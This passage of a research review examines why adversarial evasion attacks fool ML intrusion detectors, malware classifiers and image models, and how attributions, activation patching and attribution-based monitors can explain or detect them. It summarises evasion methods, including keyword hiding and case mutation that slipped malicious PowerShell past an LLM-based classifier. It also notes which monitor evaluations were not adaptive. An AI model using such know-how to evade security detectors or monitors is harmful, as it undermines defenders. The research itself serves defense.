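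The jump is suspiciously large, because the difference between 0.42 and 0.5 may be a single feature. Each model has at most ten non-robust features, and five shared features out of 12 give 0.42, while six out of 12 give 0.5. Either the extra feature matters far more than the rest, or the models have something else in common.

Architecture is one possible explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between some models and not others. On two parts of CIC-IDS2017, adversarial examples made on a small neural network often fooled other neural networks but evaded XGBoost, a gradient boosting model, only 0.64% and 3.40% of the time. Similar architectures may share both their non-robust features and the shape of their decision boundaries, and either could explain the transfer. Training models of one architecture on sets of columns that overlap by different amounts would separate these two explanations.

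### A narrow range of timings

Zhang and colleagues' account is clearest in an example about timing. They divided the values of one CIC-IDS2017 input feature, the total time between successive packets that the sender transmits, into 14 equal ranges. The malicious flows all fell into one range, while benign flows occurred in all 14. A detector can therefore learn to treat values in that range as suspicious and all others as benign. The range covers only about 7% of the scale, so a small change is enough to move a malicious flow out of it.

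They contrast this with the URG flag, which marks packets as urgent. Most flows with the flag are malicious, but a flow without it could belong to either class, so removing the flag does not make a flow look benign.

They then trained three kinds of model on three non-robust features and found that each classified most of the input space as benign. This gives a simple explanation for both evasion and transfer, which is that the malicious region is small, every model learns roughly the same one, and almost any sizable change moves an input out of it. It may also explain why Alhajjar and colleagues found, on other datasets, that random changes sometimes work as well as optimized ones.

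The robust and non-robust labels are less convincing. The table lists the 12 input features that Zhang and colleagues give as examples. DDoS attacks flood a server with traffic from many machines.

| Traffic | Input feature | Importance | Sensitivity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | URG flag count | 0.1000 | 0.3514 | Robust |
| Botnet | PSH flag count | 0.1750 | 0.6671 | Robust |
| Botnet | Mean packet length | 0.0250 | 0.0500 | Robust |
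| Botnet | Flow duration | 0.0250 | 1.0000 | Non-robust |
| Botnet | Total time between sender's packets | 0.0125 | 1.0000 | Non-robust |
| Botnet | Minimum idle time | 0.0125 | 1.0000 | Non-robust |
| DDoS | URG flag count | 0.0500 | 0.6000 | Robust |
| DDoS | ACK flag count | 0.0250 | 0.3600 | Robust |
| DDoS | Maximum idle time | 0.0125 | 0.1800 | Robust |
| DDoS | Minimum packet length | 0.1250 | 0.9950 | Non-robust |
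| DDoS | Total time between sender's packets | 0.0250 | 0.9950 | Non-robust |
| DDoS | Ratio of download to upload packets | 0.0050 | 0.9900 | Non-robust |

Four of the six features labeled robust exceed the stated threshold of 0.33. The PSH flag count is the most important feature in the table, and changing it alone evades detection for two-thirds of the botnet flows, so by ETA's definition it should be a leading example of a non-robust feature. The labels would fit a threshold between about 0.67 and 0.99, so the example compares features that almost always allow evasion with features that allow it less often.

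Importance does little to distinguish the features labeled robust from those labeled non-robust. For botnet traffic, the non-robust features are on average less important. The exact threshold also seems to matter little to the attack, whose success rate stayed between 89.5% and 90.02% when the researchers varied the threshold from 0.01 to 0.66.

### From feature vectors to packets

ETA changes feature vectors, not packets, so it can vary one input feature where altering real packets would change several. Delaying a packet, for example, can increase both the total time between the sender's packets and the duration of the flow. The three non-robust features for botnet traffic all describe time, so they may reflect one weakness rather than three.

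To keep the perturbed records realistic, Zhang and colleagues forbid changes to some features, recalculate features that depend on others, and keep each value between the minimum and maximum observed for that type of attack. The last rule is hard to reconcile with the timing example. If all malicious flows fall into one narrow range, the rule should keep perturbed flows there too. Either they did not apply the rule in the sensitivity test, or the evasion came from small differences within the range, which the division into 14 parts is too coarse to show.

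They also tested the attack on traffic from a laboratory network, where the detection rate for botnet traffic fell from 92% to 12%. But they acknowledge that their method does not modify packets directly and its constraints only approximate those of real traffic.

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the traffic itself. Their attack first finds feature values that a surrogate model would not flag, then adjusts packet timing and adds packets to bring the traffic as close as possible to those values. They tested it on Kitsune, a detector that flags traffic unlike what it has learned to reconstruct. The attack evaded Kitsune more than 97% of the time on three of six sets of traffic.

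To explain the evasions, Han and colleagues score each input feature by how far the modified traffic moved it toward the target value. Their defense deletes the most exploited features, and they report that this cut the evasion rate by more than half in most cases. The scores avoid one weakness of ETA because they come from traffic that an attacker could send. But a high score doesn't show that moving the feature changed the detector's output, since a feature that moved only as a side effect of a delay would also score high.

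Han and colleagues also found that two attacks can have similar effects on a detector but different success rates. On DDoS traffic, the evasion attack lowered the detector's malicious score by more than 99.9% on average, yet only 56% of the malicious packets evaded detection. The success rate was low because of the high original scores, not because of resistance to the perturbation. These scores were many orders of magnitude higher than for other attacks, so even a reduction this large often left them above the threshold.

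### Flaws in benchmark datasets

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of input features probably causes the vulnerability, because many kinds of model share it. But the models also share a dataset, which could be the cause instead. If the malicious flows have a narrow range of timings only because the dataset's creators ran one tool with one configuration, then timing may be a good input feature that the dataset represents badly.

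*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen et al., 2024) found questionable design choices in all seven of the popular datasets it examined. In many cases, a single input feature unrelated to how an attack works was enough to classify the traffic perfectly. In CIC-IDS2017, for example, all the denial-of-service attacks request the same web page under fixed network conditions. Setting aside errors in the flow calculations, the amount of data received from the server was therefore within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of these flows. No benign flow had a value in that range.

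This is the same pattern as in the timing example, from the same dataset, but here its origin is known. With a larger web page, the same attack would have produced a number other than 11,595 bytes. Flood and colleagues did not trace the narrow range of timings to its source, but fixed tools and network conditions could easily produce that too.

A few non-robust features may also have given high accuracy because the data was easy to classify. In their next experiment, Flood and colleagues tested LUCID, a neural network that detects DDoS attacks using ten features from each of the first ten packets, or 100 values. They replaced it with a random forest that used only three values: the total TCP size, the total packet size and the duration. Both were 99.7% accurate. After the researchers removed failed connection attempts from the data, the forest made no errors. High accuracy from a few features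 on such easy data is little evidence of whether those features are robust.

Dataset flaws can also make evasion attacks look more effective than they are. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the "time to live" value (TTL) together separate malicious from benign traffic with 98% accuracy, although neither has any apparent connection with how the network attacks work. Flood and colleagues took malicious records, changed the protocol to UDP and set the TTL to values typical of benign traffic. They compared this with AJSMA, a published evasion attack that uses a model's gradients. AJSMA succeeded every time against the neural network that supplied the gradients, but 79.0% of the time against other neural networks and 16.6% against decision trees. Changing only the protocol and TTL succeeded every time against all of these models.

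The two evaluations differed, because the simple change needs no gradients. Some attacks would probably stop working over UDP, though AJSMA's rules allow the conversion. Still, the result shows that transfer does not require similar gradients or architectures.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* that network intrusion datasets are prone to error because the volume and complexity of network traffic make them laborious to produce. Flood and colleagues, who reviewed 38 papers, report that researchers who use the resulting tables of statistics rarely look at the underlying packets.

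The dataset explanation and ETA's explanation are compatible, because an input feature that reflects a flaw in the data can also be important and sensitive. But they imply different repairs, and a new recording could help decide between them. If the narrow range of timings came from the original setup, running the same attack with varied tools, targets and network conditions should widen it, and a detector retrained on the new recording should be harder to evade by changing the timing. If the range stayed narrow, timing would be a real property of the attack, though one that an attacker can still change.

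### Finding shortcuts with Trustee

Unlike Flood and colleagues, whose manual audit starts from the data, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) start from the trained model in *AI/ML for Network Security*. Their tool, Trustee, builds a decision tree that imitates a detector, so an expert can check the tree's rules for suspicious ones.

The tree's predictions have to match the detector's closely, which the researchers measure with an F1 score, and the tree has to be small enough to read. Because different samples of the data can produce different trees, Trustee builds several and selects the one whose predictions agree most with those of the others. A report then helps the user look for three problems: shortcuts, accidental correlations, and failure on data unlike the training data. Jacobs and colleagues prefer this global explanation to LIME or SHAP because explanations of single predictions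 can mislead, depending on which samples the user examines.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), which introduces a platform for collecting network data, describes a case that closely resembles the invented detector with the "time to live" (TTL) shortcut. The researchers applied Trustee to four models, and the resulting trees all had the same top part, which relied on the TTL. They checked their university's network and found that almost all the machines producing benign traffic had the same TTL, because the network had a flat structure. LIME and SHAP gave results consistent with a TTL shortcut, but the researchers judged these results insufficient to confirm it.

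Once they had removed that shortcut, all the models relied on a second one, the initial window size, which limits how much data the other computer may send. The researchers then changed how they collected the data and saw no obvious shortcuts in models trained on the new data.

The researchers traced the first shortcut to a physical cause and changed the data in response to the second. Their work shows that deleting one suspicious column may not be enough, because a model can then rely on another flaw in the same recording. An attack on the TTL would probably have transferred between the four models, though the researchers were studying how well models generalize to other networks, not evasion.

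Trustee's tree imitates the detector on ordinary traffic, but the two can disagree on perturbed traffic. A rule in the tree is therefore only a hypothesis about why an evasion works, which a researcher can test by changing the input feature it uses and running the original detector. Jacobs and colleagues also warn that while finding a shortcut proves that a detector is unreliable, a detector may still be unsound when none is found.

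### Unimportant features that still allow evasion

ETA looks for fragile features only among the most important ones, and an earlier study suggests that this can miss some fragile features. In *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the packets of a connection in order. They allowed the attacker only to increase packet lengths and the time between packets, and still found adversarial examples for about 80% of the malicious flows.

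To measure importance, they trained a version of the network that could cope with missing inputs, by randomly hiding features during training and marking them as missing in its input. With this version, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points when they hid the destination port, but by only 0.1 when they hid the packet length and by no measurable amount when they hid the time between packets. Packet length and timing, the two features that allowed the evasions, were therefore among the least important.

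Redundancy can explain this. Suppose two input features contain the same evidence, and either one reduces a detector's loss by 0.8. Hiding one does not increase the loss, because the other is still there. SAGE would give each an importance of 0.4, the average of the 0.8 it contributes when added first and the 0 it contributes when added second. The same feature can therefore be important by one method and unimportant by another.

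Hiding a feature is also different from falsifying it. A network that knows a value is missing can rely on the others, but it treats a false value as real evidence. Hartl and colleagues therefore distinguish importance from sensitivity, the potential of a feature to cause a misclassification. They estimate sensitivity by the mutual information between an input feature X and the network's prediction Y:

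$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right].$$

This is zero if the prediction is independent of the feature and grows as the feature's value reveals more about the prediction. By this measure, the protocol had a substantial effect, although hiding it barely changed accuracy.

Mutual information is an indirect measure of how a feature influences a prediction. The two can vary together because a correlated feature influences the prediction. Hartl and colleagues also calculated mutual information from ordinary traffic, which does not contain every value an attacker can choose. ETA's method of changing a feature and observing the result is closer to a causal test.

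Removing packet length and timing from the detector made it completely resistant to the attack, because the rules allowed the attacker to change only those two features. More usefully, the removal barely reduced the share of flows in CIC-IDS2017 that the detector classified correctly, from 99.7% to 99.3%. Its accuracy on individual packets fell further, from 99.1% to 96.7%, so the two features seem to matter most early in a connection, before other evidence has accumulated.

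Hartl and colleagues left out the TTL from the start because they expected it to cause unwanted predictions, so it cannot explain their evasions, though other flaws in the same datasets might. The attack often moved packet length and timing toward values that the network generally rated as less suspicious, but not always, which suggests that the effect of one feature depended on the others.

### One header field and 94% evasion

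The TTL appears again in an experiment that used attributions to choose what to attack. In *When Explanations Help Attackers*, Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on InSDN, a dataset from a virtual test network. The detector reads six features, including the TTL, from each of the first ten packets of a connection, and its F1 score was 99.96%.

They used SHAP to explain 100 malicious connections and took the median attribution for each input feature. The TTL accounted for more than 40% of the total attribution for every type of attack. They then tested 100 other malicious connections, and changing only the fourth packet's TTL let 94% of them evade detection.

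For comparison, they chose up to three of the 60 values in a connection at random and changed them one at a time, which evaded detection for 54% of connections. Comparing against this figure understates the benefit of the attributions, because the random method had up to three attempts. If the attempts were independent, each succeeded about 23% of the time, since 1 − 0.77³ is about 0.54. But 23% is high for an arbitrary change to one value, so the detector must have had many weak points besides the one that SHAP identified.

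Mangiacapre and colleagues write that the random changes produced a ranking close to SHAP's. This holds for the TTL and the window size but not for packet direction or the TCP flags. Packet direction had 11% to 27% of the attribution, yet changing it never evaded detection. The TCP flags had very little attribution, but changing them in some packets evaded detection on every attempt. Each of these rates probably rests on only a few attempts, since at most 300 random changes were spread over 60 positions. The mismatch is still to be expected, because importance and sensitivity are different.

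SHAP identified the TTL as influential, but finding out why required looking at the data. Most benign connections had a TTL of 128, a common default, in their fourth packet, and no malicious sample did. The benign and malicious traffic may have come from machines with different operating systems, as in the example of the invented detector.

The attack had to raise the TTL well above 128, which does not fit this explanation. The successful adversarial examples therefore did not imitate benign traffic. Mangiacapre and colleagues suggest that the other input features compensated for small changes to the TTL. The network may have learned that a higher TTL always makes a connection less suspicious, in which case an extreme value could outweigh the other features. Recording the network's output for every possible TTL, with the other features fixed, would test this.

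### Harmless messages that raise alarms

An attacker can also cause the opposite error, making a detector flag harmless traffic. In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) studied MQTT, a protocol that industrial sensors use to report readings. They padded valid messages with blank characters, which left the readings unchanged. Four detectors misclassified between 80.19% and 100% of the padded messages as attacks.

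The detectors had classified all the original MQTT messages in the test data correctly and with high confidence. Ahsan and Liu connect this confidence with the training data, the public dataset Edge-IIoTset. About 20% of its benign packets use MQTT, but none of its 14 attack types does. A detector could therefore have learned that MQTT traffic is always benign. The success of the padding shows that it had learned something less stable, and that messages classified with high confidence can still be close to the decision boundary in some directions.

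Ahsan and Liu used several methods to explain the errors, starting with the distance between the padded messages and the originals. The average distance was 21.99, compared with about 4 for actual attacks. By this measure the padded messages were far from the originals, although the padding did not change their meaning. This explains why the detectors might behave unpredictably, but not why they classified the messages as attacks. The padded messages also had little in common with actual attacks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.40 for the original messages.

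Next, they examined one detector's hidden layer with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data as a two-dimensional map. In one map, the padded messages partly overlapped with "uploading" attacks, the class the detector had assigned them to, while the original messages formed a separate group. In another map, which used a different measure of distance, the original messages also overlapped with the attacks. The detector had classified the original messages correctly, so overlap on the map doesn't reliably indicate how the detector classifies a message.

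SHAP gave the more specific result that the length of the MQTT message had the most influence on the errors, with high values pushing the detector toward "attack". This makes sense, because padding lengthens the message. One of the four detectors used no MQTT features but made the same kind of error, probably because a longer MQTT message also changes the features of the TCP packets that carry it.

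The TCP checksum was also influential. Computers use this number to check for transmission errors. It changes when any part of a message changes, but its value doesn't indicate whether the message is harmful. A detector that relies on the checksum has probably memorized coincidences in its training data. Unlike the distances and the map, the attribution reveals a fault that an expert can recognize immediately.

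The change of network, rather than the padding, could explain the result. Ahsan and Liu recorded the padded messages in their own laboratory, but the detectors had been trained on traffic from another network. Features such as the checksum can differ between networks even without padding. If the detectors also flagged unpadded messages from the laboratory, the change of network would be at least part of the cause.

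Retraining a detector with some padded messages labeled as benign removed the errors, but it changed other predictions. In the version whose results changed least overall, the detection rate fell from 51% to 0% for port scans, in which an attacker looks for open services, and from 92% to 19% for one kind of database attack, but rose from 14% to 89% for password attacks. Overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%, because benign traffic dominates the dataset. Some of these shifts may come from retraining alone, since a detector that cannot distinguish two attacks may tend toward a different label each time it is trained. Retraining without the padded messages would show how much of the change has this cause.

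## Tracing a misclassification through a model's internal components

An attribution can identify the input feature, such as message length, behind an intrusion detector's error, but not what the network did with that feature. In a causal intervention, researchers change or remove a component inside the model and check whether the output changes. LIME and SHAP also measure the effect of changes, but only changes to the input. Interventions on internal components can show where, between input and output, a prediction went wrong.

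### Copying and disabling components

The main technique is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a component's activations from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. The component can be a whole layer, a single neuron or an attention head, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, for example from one word to another.

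Let m be a score, such as the margin by which a detector prefers "malicious" to "benign". The patch score is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied activations transfer:

$$\text{patch score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

Suppose a malicious script has a margin of 4 and a benign one has a margin of −2. Copying one head's output from the malicious run into the benign run raises the benign script's margin to 1. The patch score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so this head's output is enough to produce half of the difference between the two margins.

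The researcher tests whether the head is necessary by disabling it in the malicious run. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two common ways to do this: setting the head's output to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs. If the margin falls only from 4 to 3.5, other components probably carry much of the same evidence, which is how a component can be sufficient without being necessary.

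Both tests can mislead. Copied activations may not fit the rest of the run, leaving the network in a state no real input would produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that the network may then give the expected output through a pathway it does not normally use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with other tests, including control experiments that patch unrelated components.

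### Units that an attack promotes or suppresses

Early studies of image models mostly recorded how an attack changed the activations. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) matched the units of an image classifier to the concepts they respond to. When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a studio couch, responses to lamps weakened in a deep layer and responses to sofas grew.

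Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a prediction. They concluded that a network misclassified a perturbed panda as a monkey because it failed to detect the outline of the panda's ear and detected a monkey's face that was not there. This explanation is unusually specific, but it concerns a single image. Neurons with similar roles can also replace one another, so another run might select a different set.

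*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) compares successful and failed PGD attacks. In successful attacks, the neurons most important to the true class became less active and those most important to the wrong class became more active. In failed attacks, all neurons became less active. The network computes its class scores from late-layer activations, so a successful attack unavoidably shifts them somewhat toward the wrong class, and finding that shift does not show where the error began.

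Kulkarni and Weng then kept only the neurons important to the class the network seemed to detect. Under adaptive attacks, this improved robustness by an average of only about 1.5%. The small gain does not refute their account, because the method has to predict the class from the attacked image, and it keeps the wrong neurons when that prediction is wrong.

### Following attacked images through a network

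*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) followed 500 imperceptibly perturbed images through a vision transformer with 12 layers. In the first three layers, the network represented each perturbed image almost exactly like the original. The two representations grew less similar over the next six layers and diverged sharply in the last three, where the perturbed image's representation came to resemble that of an image from another class. The attack was designed to produce this final resemblance, so the informative finding is that it developed gradually.

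They then identified the neurons that were important only for perturbed images and reduced their activations. Without retraining, the network reached 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples. This suggests that these neurons help cause the errors. But the researchers list only general-purpose attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, and an adaptive attack might work through other neurons.

Interventions have been more precise for typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image. The text is plainly visible, unlike a small perturbation, but it doesn't change the true class of the object. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) ran a CLIP model on images with and without the added text. They used patching to find the connections that carried the text's effect, then suppressed the activity associated with the text along those connections. This reduced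 the attack success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% for large text, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random sets of the same number of connections did not have this effect, which is good evidence that the connections they found were a cause of the misclassification.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identified attention heads that respond mainly to text and redirected their attention away from the image. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%.

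*Dyslexify* (2025) found that information about text appears abruptly in the second half of CLIP's layers, whereas Żukowska and colleagues could already block the attack in early layers. Both findings can be right, because *Dyslexify* examined the position where CLIP collects its summary of the whole image. Early layers may process the text at other positions before later attention heads copy it to this one.

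Typographic attacks are probably easier to trace than small perturbations because they exploit a distinct ability, reading. If a small perturbation works through many overlapping internal features, as in the superposition account, there may be no small group of components to find.

### A restored answer can mislead

An intervention can correct an error without removing its cause. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked toxic-comment classifiers by replacing words, which reduced accuracy on the attacked comments to nearly zero. They then disabled the attention heads one at a time. For one classifier, disabling a single head restored 70.4 percentage points of accuracy.

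That head was also the most important for classifying ordinary comments. Disabling it lowered accuracy on a balanced test set from 79.88% to 68.30%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the attack exploits a bottleneck the classifier depends on.

The mix of attacked comments suggests a simpler explanation. The attack succeeded on 2,415 comments from a set with only 583 toxic ones, so at least three-quarters of the successes were harmless comments that the classifier now called toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that such heads detect toxicity. Disabling one makes the classifier answer "not toxic" more often, which is correct for most of these comments whether or not the attack worked through that head. Reporting the recovery separately for toxic and harmless comments would show how much of the 70.4 points has this cause.

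### A security model and its base model

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) uses interventions to study how a malware classifier classifies scripts and why some evasions succeed. The scripts are written in PowerShell, a language for managing Windows computers. The classifier, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B with further training on security text. Fetterman compared it with a base model, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

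The main experiments used 293 pairs of length-limited scripts, with one malicious and one benign script in each pair. Both scripts in a pair contain the same suspicious indicator, so its presence alone cannot distinguish them. Fetterman started with 380 pairs and kept those in which the classifier judged both scripts correctly.

Together, four attention heads in Layer 12 (counting from 0) strongly affected the verdict. Patching them cut the average margin of "malicious" over "benign" by 81%, from about 4.71 to 0.89, and flipped 87 of the 293 predictions. Disabling them lowered the margin by about 1.89.

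Fetterman describes patching as a test of sufficiency, in which activations from a malicious script should make a benign one look malicious. But the reported figures measure how much patching weakened a malicious verdict, which is closer to a test of necessity. They show that the verdict depends heavily on these heads, but are weaker evidence that the heads alone could produce it.

The table gives the effect of patching the four heads for each family of scripts, named after the indicator that its scripts contain.

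| Family | Pairs | Average change in margin | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DownloadFile | 146 | −5.05 | 16% |
| DownloadString | 43 | −4.12 | 51% |
| FromBase64String | 35 | −1.29 | 34% |
| IEX | 25 | −3.48 | 44% |
| Invoke-WebRequest | 19 | −1.86 | 47% |
| Invoke-Expression | 18 | −1.66 | 56% |
| -EncodedCommand | 7 | −1.27 | 0% |

About 70% of the predictions did not flip, so other components must also contribute to the classification. But the share of flips is a poor measure of the heads' influence. DownloadFile scripts had the largest change in margin but one of the lowest shares of flips, probably because their margins were already large. They also make up half of the pairs, and without them the average change in margin would be about −2.6 instead of −3.8.

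No prediction flipped in the -EncodedCommand family, where Fetterman considers the evidence weakest. Seven pairs are too few to tell whether the classifier uses a different mechanism for these scripts or the same heads have less effect.

### An inherited route

Llama uses much the same route. In both models, the same head in the first layer responds to suspicious content, and heads in Layer 12 pass the evidence on. Two of Foundation-Sec's four heads are also among the three most important in Llama. Fetterman concludes that security training concentrated an existing detector in fewer heads rather than creating a new one.

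The shared route is good evidence that Foundation-Sec inherited it from Llama, but it is harder to tell which part of the training caused the differences between the two models. Foundation-Sec's developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on security text and then separately trained the result to follow instructions. The Llama model in the comparison started from the same base model but received different instruction training, so some of the differences may come from that rather than from the security text.

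### Evidence that the model computes but overrides

To study evasion, Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts that the classifier had labeled correctly, without changing their behavior. The rewrites fall into four categories: keyword hiding, string construction, execution indirection and case mutation. Fetterman ran them in three sets and counted how often each model labeled a rewritten script benign.

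| Set of rewritten scripts | Scripts | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rewrites | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Reconstruction of commands or text | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Case mutation | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Nine of Foundation-Sec's 19 misses involved case mutation, eight involved keyword hiding and two involved string construction. Execution indirection caused none. The misses were concentrated in a few techniques, and Fetterman tried most of these on only four scripts each, so the totals are not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

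Keyword hiding in the Invoke-WebRequest family evaded Foundation-Sec in all four attempts, and this is the case where Fetterman localized the cause best. The attention heads in Layer 12 still produced evidence that the script was malicious. But before Layer 13, the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, reversed the effect of that evidence, pushing the verdict toward "benign". In Llama, the signal at this point still pointed toward "malicious".

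"Reversed" may be too specific, because Fetterman attributes the effect to feed-forward blocks spread across Layers 0 to 12, and only the last comes after the heads in Layer 12. The earlier blocks cannot reverse evidence that the heads have not yet produced, but they can add evidence for "benign" that outweighs it. Copying each block's output from the original script into the rewritten one would show which blocks matter. Fetterman leaves to future work how their effects combine.

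Llama's zero misses could also be explained without reversal. Its average margin for malicious scripts was 8.15, compared with 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, so a rewrite had to change Llama's score more to succeed. Llama also labeled benign scripts malicious more often, and a model that does this tends to miss fewer rewritten malicious scripts. A fairer comparison would adjust both models to the same false alarm rate.

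The failures also depended on the model's instructions. When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose, the misses in the Invoke-WebRequest family disappeared, but misses from case mutation rose from 5 to 12 on the 43 scripts in this comparison. Llama still missed none.

### Flagging risky commands in advance

Fetterman also proposes a test that can flag risky families using only unmodified scripts. It replaces the internal representation of the suspicious command with an average over the model's whole vocabulary, then measures how the malicious margin changes. The margin should normally fall, because the replacement removes evidence of malice. A family is suspect if the margin falls in the base model but rises in the fine-tuned one.

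Invoke-WebRequest was the only family where the effect clearly reversed between models. Removing the command lowered the margin by 1.60 in Llama but raised it by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec. Hiding the keyword then succeeded every time in this family, so the test had identified a real weakness without using any rewritten scripts.

But the family accounted for only 4 of the 19 misses. Invoke-Expression and its short form, IEX, accounted for 13, and the test did not single them out. One correct warning is weak evidence for the test, because at least three of the seven families had misses, so a family chosen at random would have had about a 40% or greater chance of being vulnerable.

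The result alone doesn't explain the evasion either. If removing the command makes a script look more malicious, we might expect hiding its name to make evasion harder. Fetterman suggests that the rewrite also disrupts how the model uses the rest of the script, and that this disruption has the stronger effect. The test can indicate that a command's role has changed, but not which rewrites will exploit the change.

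### Why this comes closer to a cause

Fetterman studied only one pair of models, so other security models may fail in other ways. Still, the interventions distinguish two failures that could look the same in an attribution. A classifier might miss a rewritten script because it no longer detects anything malicious, or because it detects the malicious content and then overrides it. In either case, an attribution over the script's words could show that the rewritten command no longer supports a malicious verdict. Amich and Eshete's attribution metrics would count that change as helping the attack, but would not show what happened to the evidence from the rest of the script.

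How to repair the classifier depends on which failure occurred. If it detects nothing malicious, it needs training to recognize the rewritten form. If it computes the evidence but overrides it, a defender could try to correct the later processing or read the evidence directly from the heads in Layer 12. The defender can test such a repair by intervening on the model as it classifies rewritten scripts that were not used to find the heads.

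## Using explanations to detect adversarial inputs

Tracing how a single adversarial input fools a model takes expert work, but a defender may be able to detect such inputs without knowing why they succeed. Several research groups have built monitors, separate models that examine the attribution of each prediction instead of the input itself. They reason that a small perturbation can leave an input looking ordinary and still change which features the prediction depends on.

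For example, an intrusion detector might normally classify connections as benign because of their packet sizes and destination port. An attacker slightly alters a malicious connection, keeping every feature value within its usual range. If the detector classifies the altered connection as benign mainly because of the time between packets, the attribution is unusual even though its feature values are not.

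To build a monitor, the defender first computes attributions for many clean inputs. The next step is to learn their usual pattern, often with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild it. After training on clean attributions, an autoencoder A should rebuild familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for an input x, the reconstruction error is

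$$s(x) = \|\phi(x) - A(\phi(x))\|_2^2.$$

The monitor flags any input whose error exceeds a threshold. The defender can set this threshold so that only a small share of clean inputs, such as 1%, exceeds it. Training requires no adversarial examples, so the monitor might also catch new attacks.

### Early monitors for images

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built an early detector that needed adversarial examples for training. They computed SHAP values for the neurons in a late layer of an image classifier rather than for the input pixels. On CIFAR-10, 64 neurons and ten classes gave 640 values per image, which they called a signature. They trained a neural network to distinguish the signatures of clean images from those of adversarial examples.

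The monitor had an AUC of about 0.97 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The AUC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean input, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was about the same for attacks that were not in the training data. Fidel and colleagues left attacks adapted to the monitor for future work.

The attributions may have contributed little. In a network of this kind, each class score is a weighted sum of the late neurons' activations. If SHAP explains those scores, a neuron's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation. The signature would then contain no information that the activations lack, and a monitor trained directly on the activations might do as well.

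Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, built a detector without training on adversarial examples. For each digit in MNIST, they trained an autoencoder on gradient attributions of clean images. When the classifier labels a new image as a 7, the autoencoder for 7s reconstructs its attribution, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is adversarial. With an ε of 0.1, the average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but used only standard attacks, which aren't designed to keep the attribution normal.

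### Monitors for network traffic

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, applied the method to CIC-IoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices. They trained an intrusion detector, computed SHAP values for its 39 input features, and then trained an autoencoder on the values for clean records.

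They tested the monitor on 10,000 clean records and 10,000 adversarial ones from each of three attacks. It detected 99.48% of the FGSM records, all of the PGD records and 99.04% of those from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. It also flagged 45 of the clean records (0.45%). All three attacks targeted the intrusion detector alone, so this was not an adaptive test.

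It is also unclear how much of this success came from the attributions. Gradient attacks can change related input features independently, producing traffic records that are abnormal in themselves. An autoencoder trained on the records instead of their attributions might detect these records just as well. The comparison model, an adversarially trained autoencoder, missed up to 33.51% of adversarial records, but Sharma and colleagues describe its training inconsistently, once as using FGSM examples and once as using only clean data.

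According to their formula, the monitor learned only from the attributions of malicious records. If the clean test records were also all malicious, the 0.45% does not apply to benign traffic, which makes up most of an ordinary network's traffic. Their analysis of individual features also seems to contain an error, because the published SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, which is very unlikely for two different attacks.

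*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) studied two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which read five consecutive flows at a time. Both were about 96% accurate on the TON_IoT dataset, which contains normal traffic and nine types of attack. FGSM with an ε of 0.1 lowered accuracy to 60.9% for the LSTM and 51.3% for the GRU, and PGD lowered it to about 33% and 35%, respectively.

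Their monitor measures how far the attributions move between an original input x and its perturbed version x′. With F input features, this drift is

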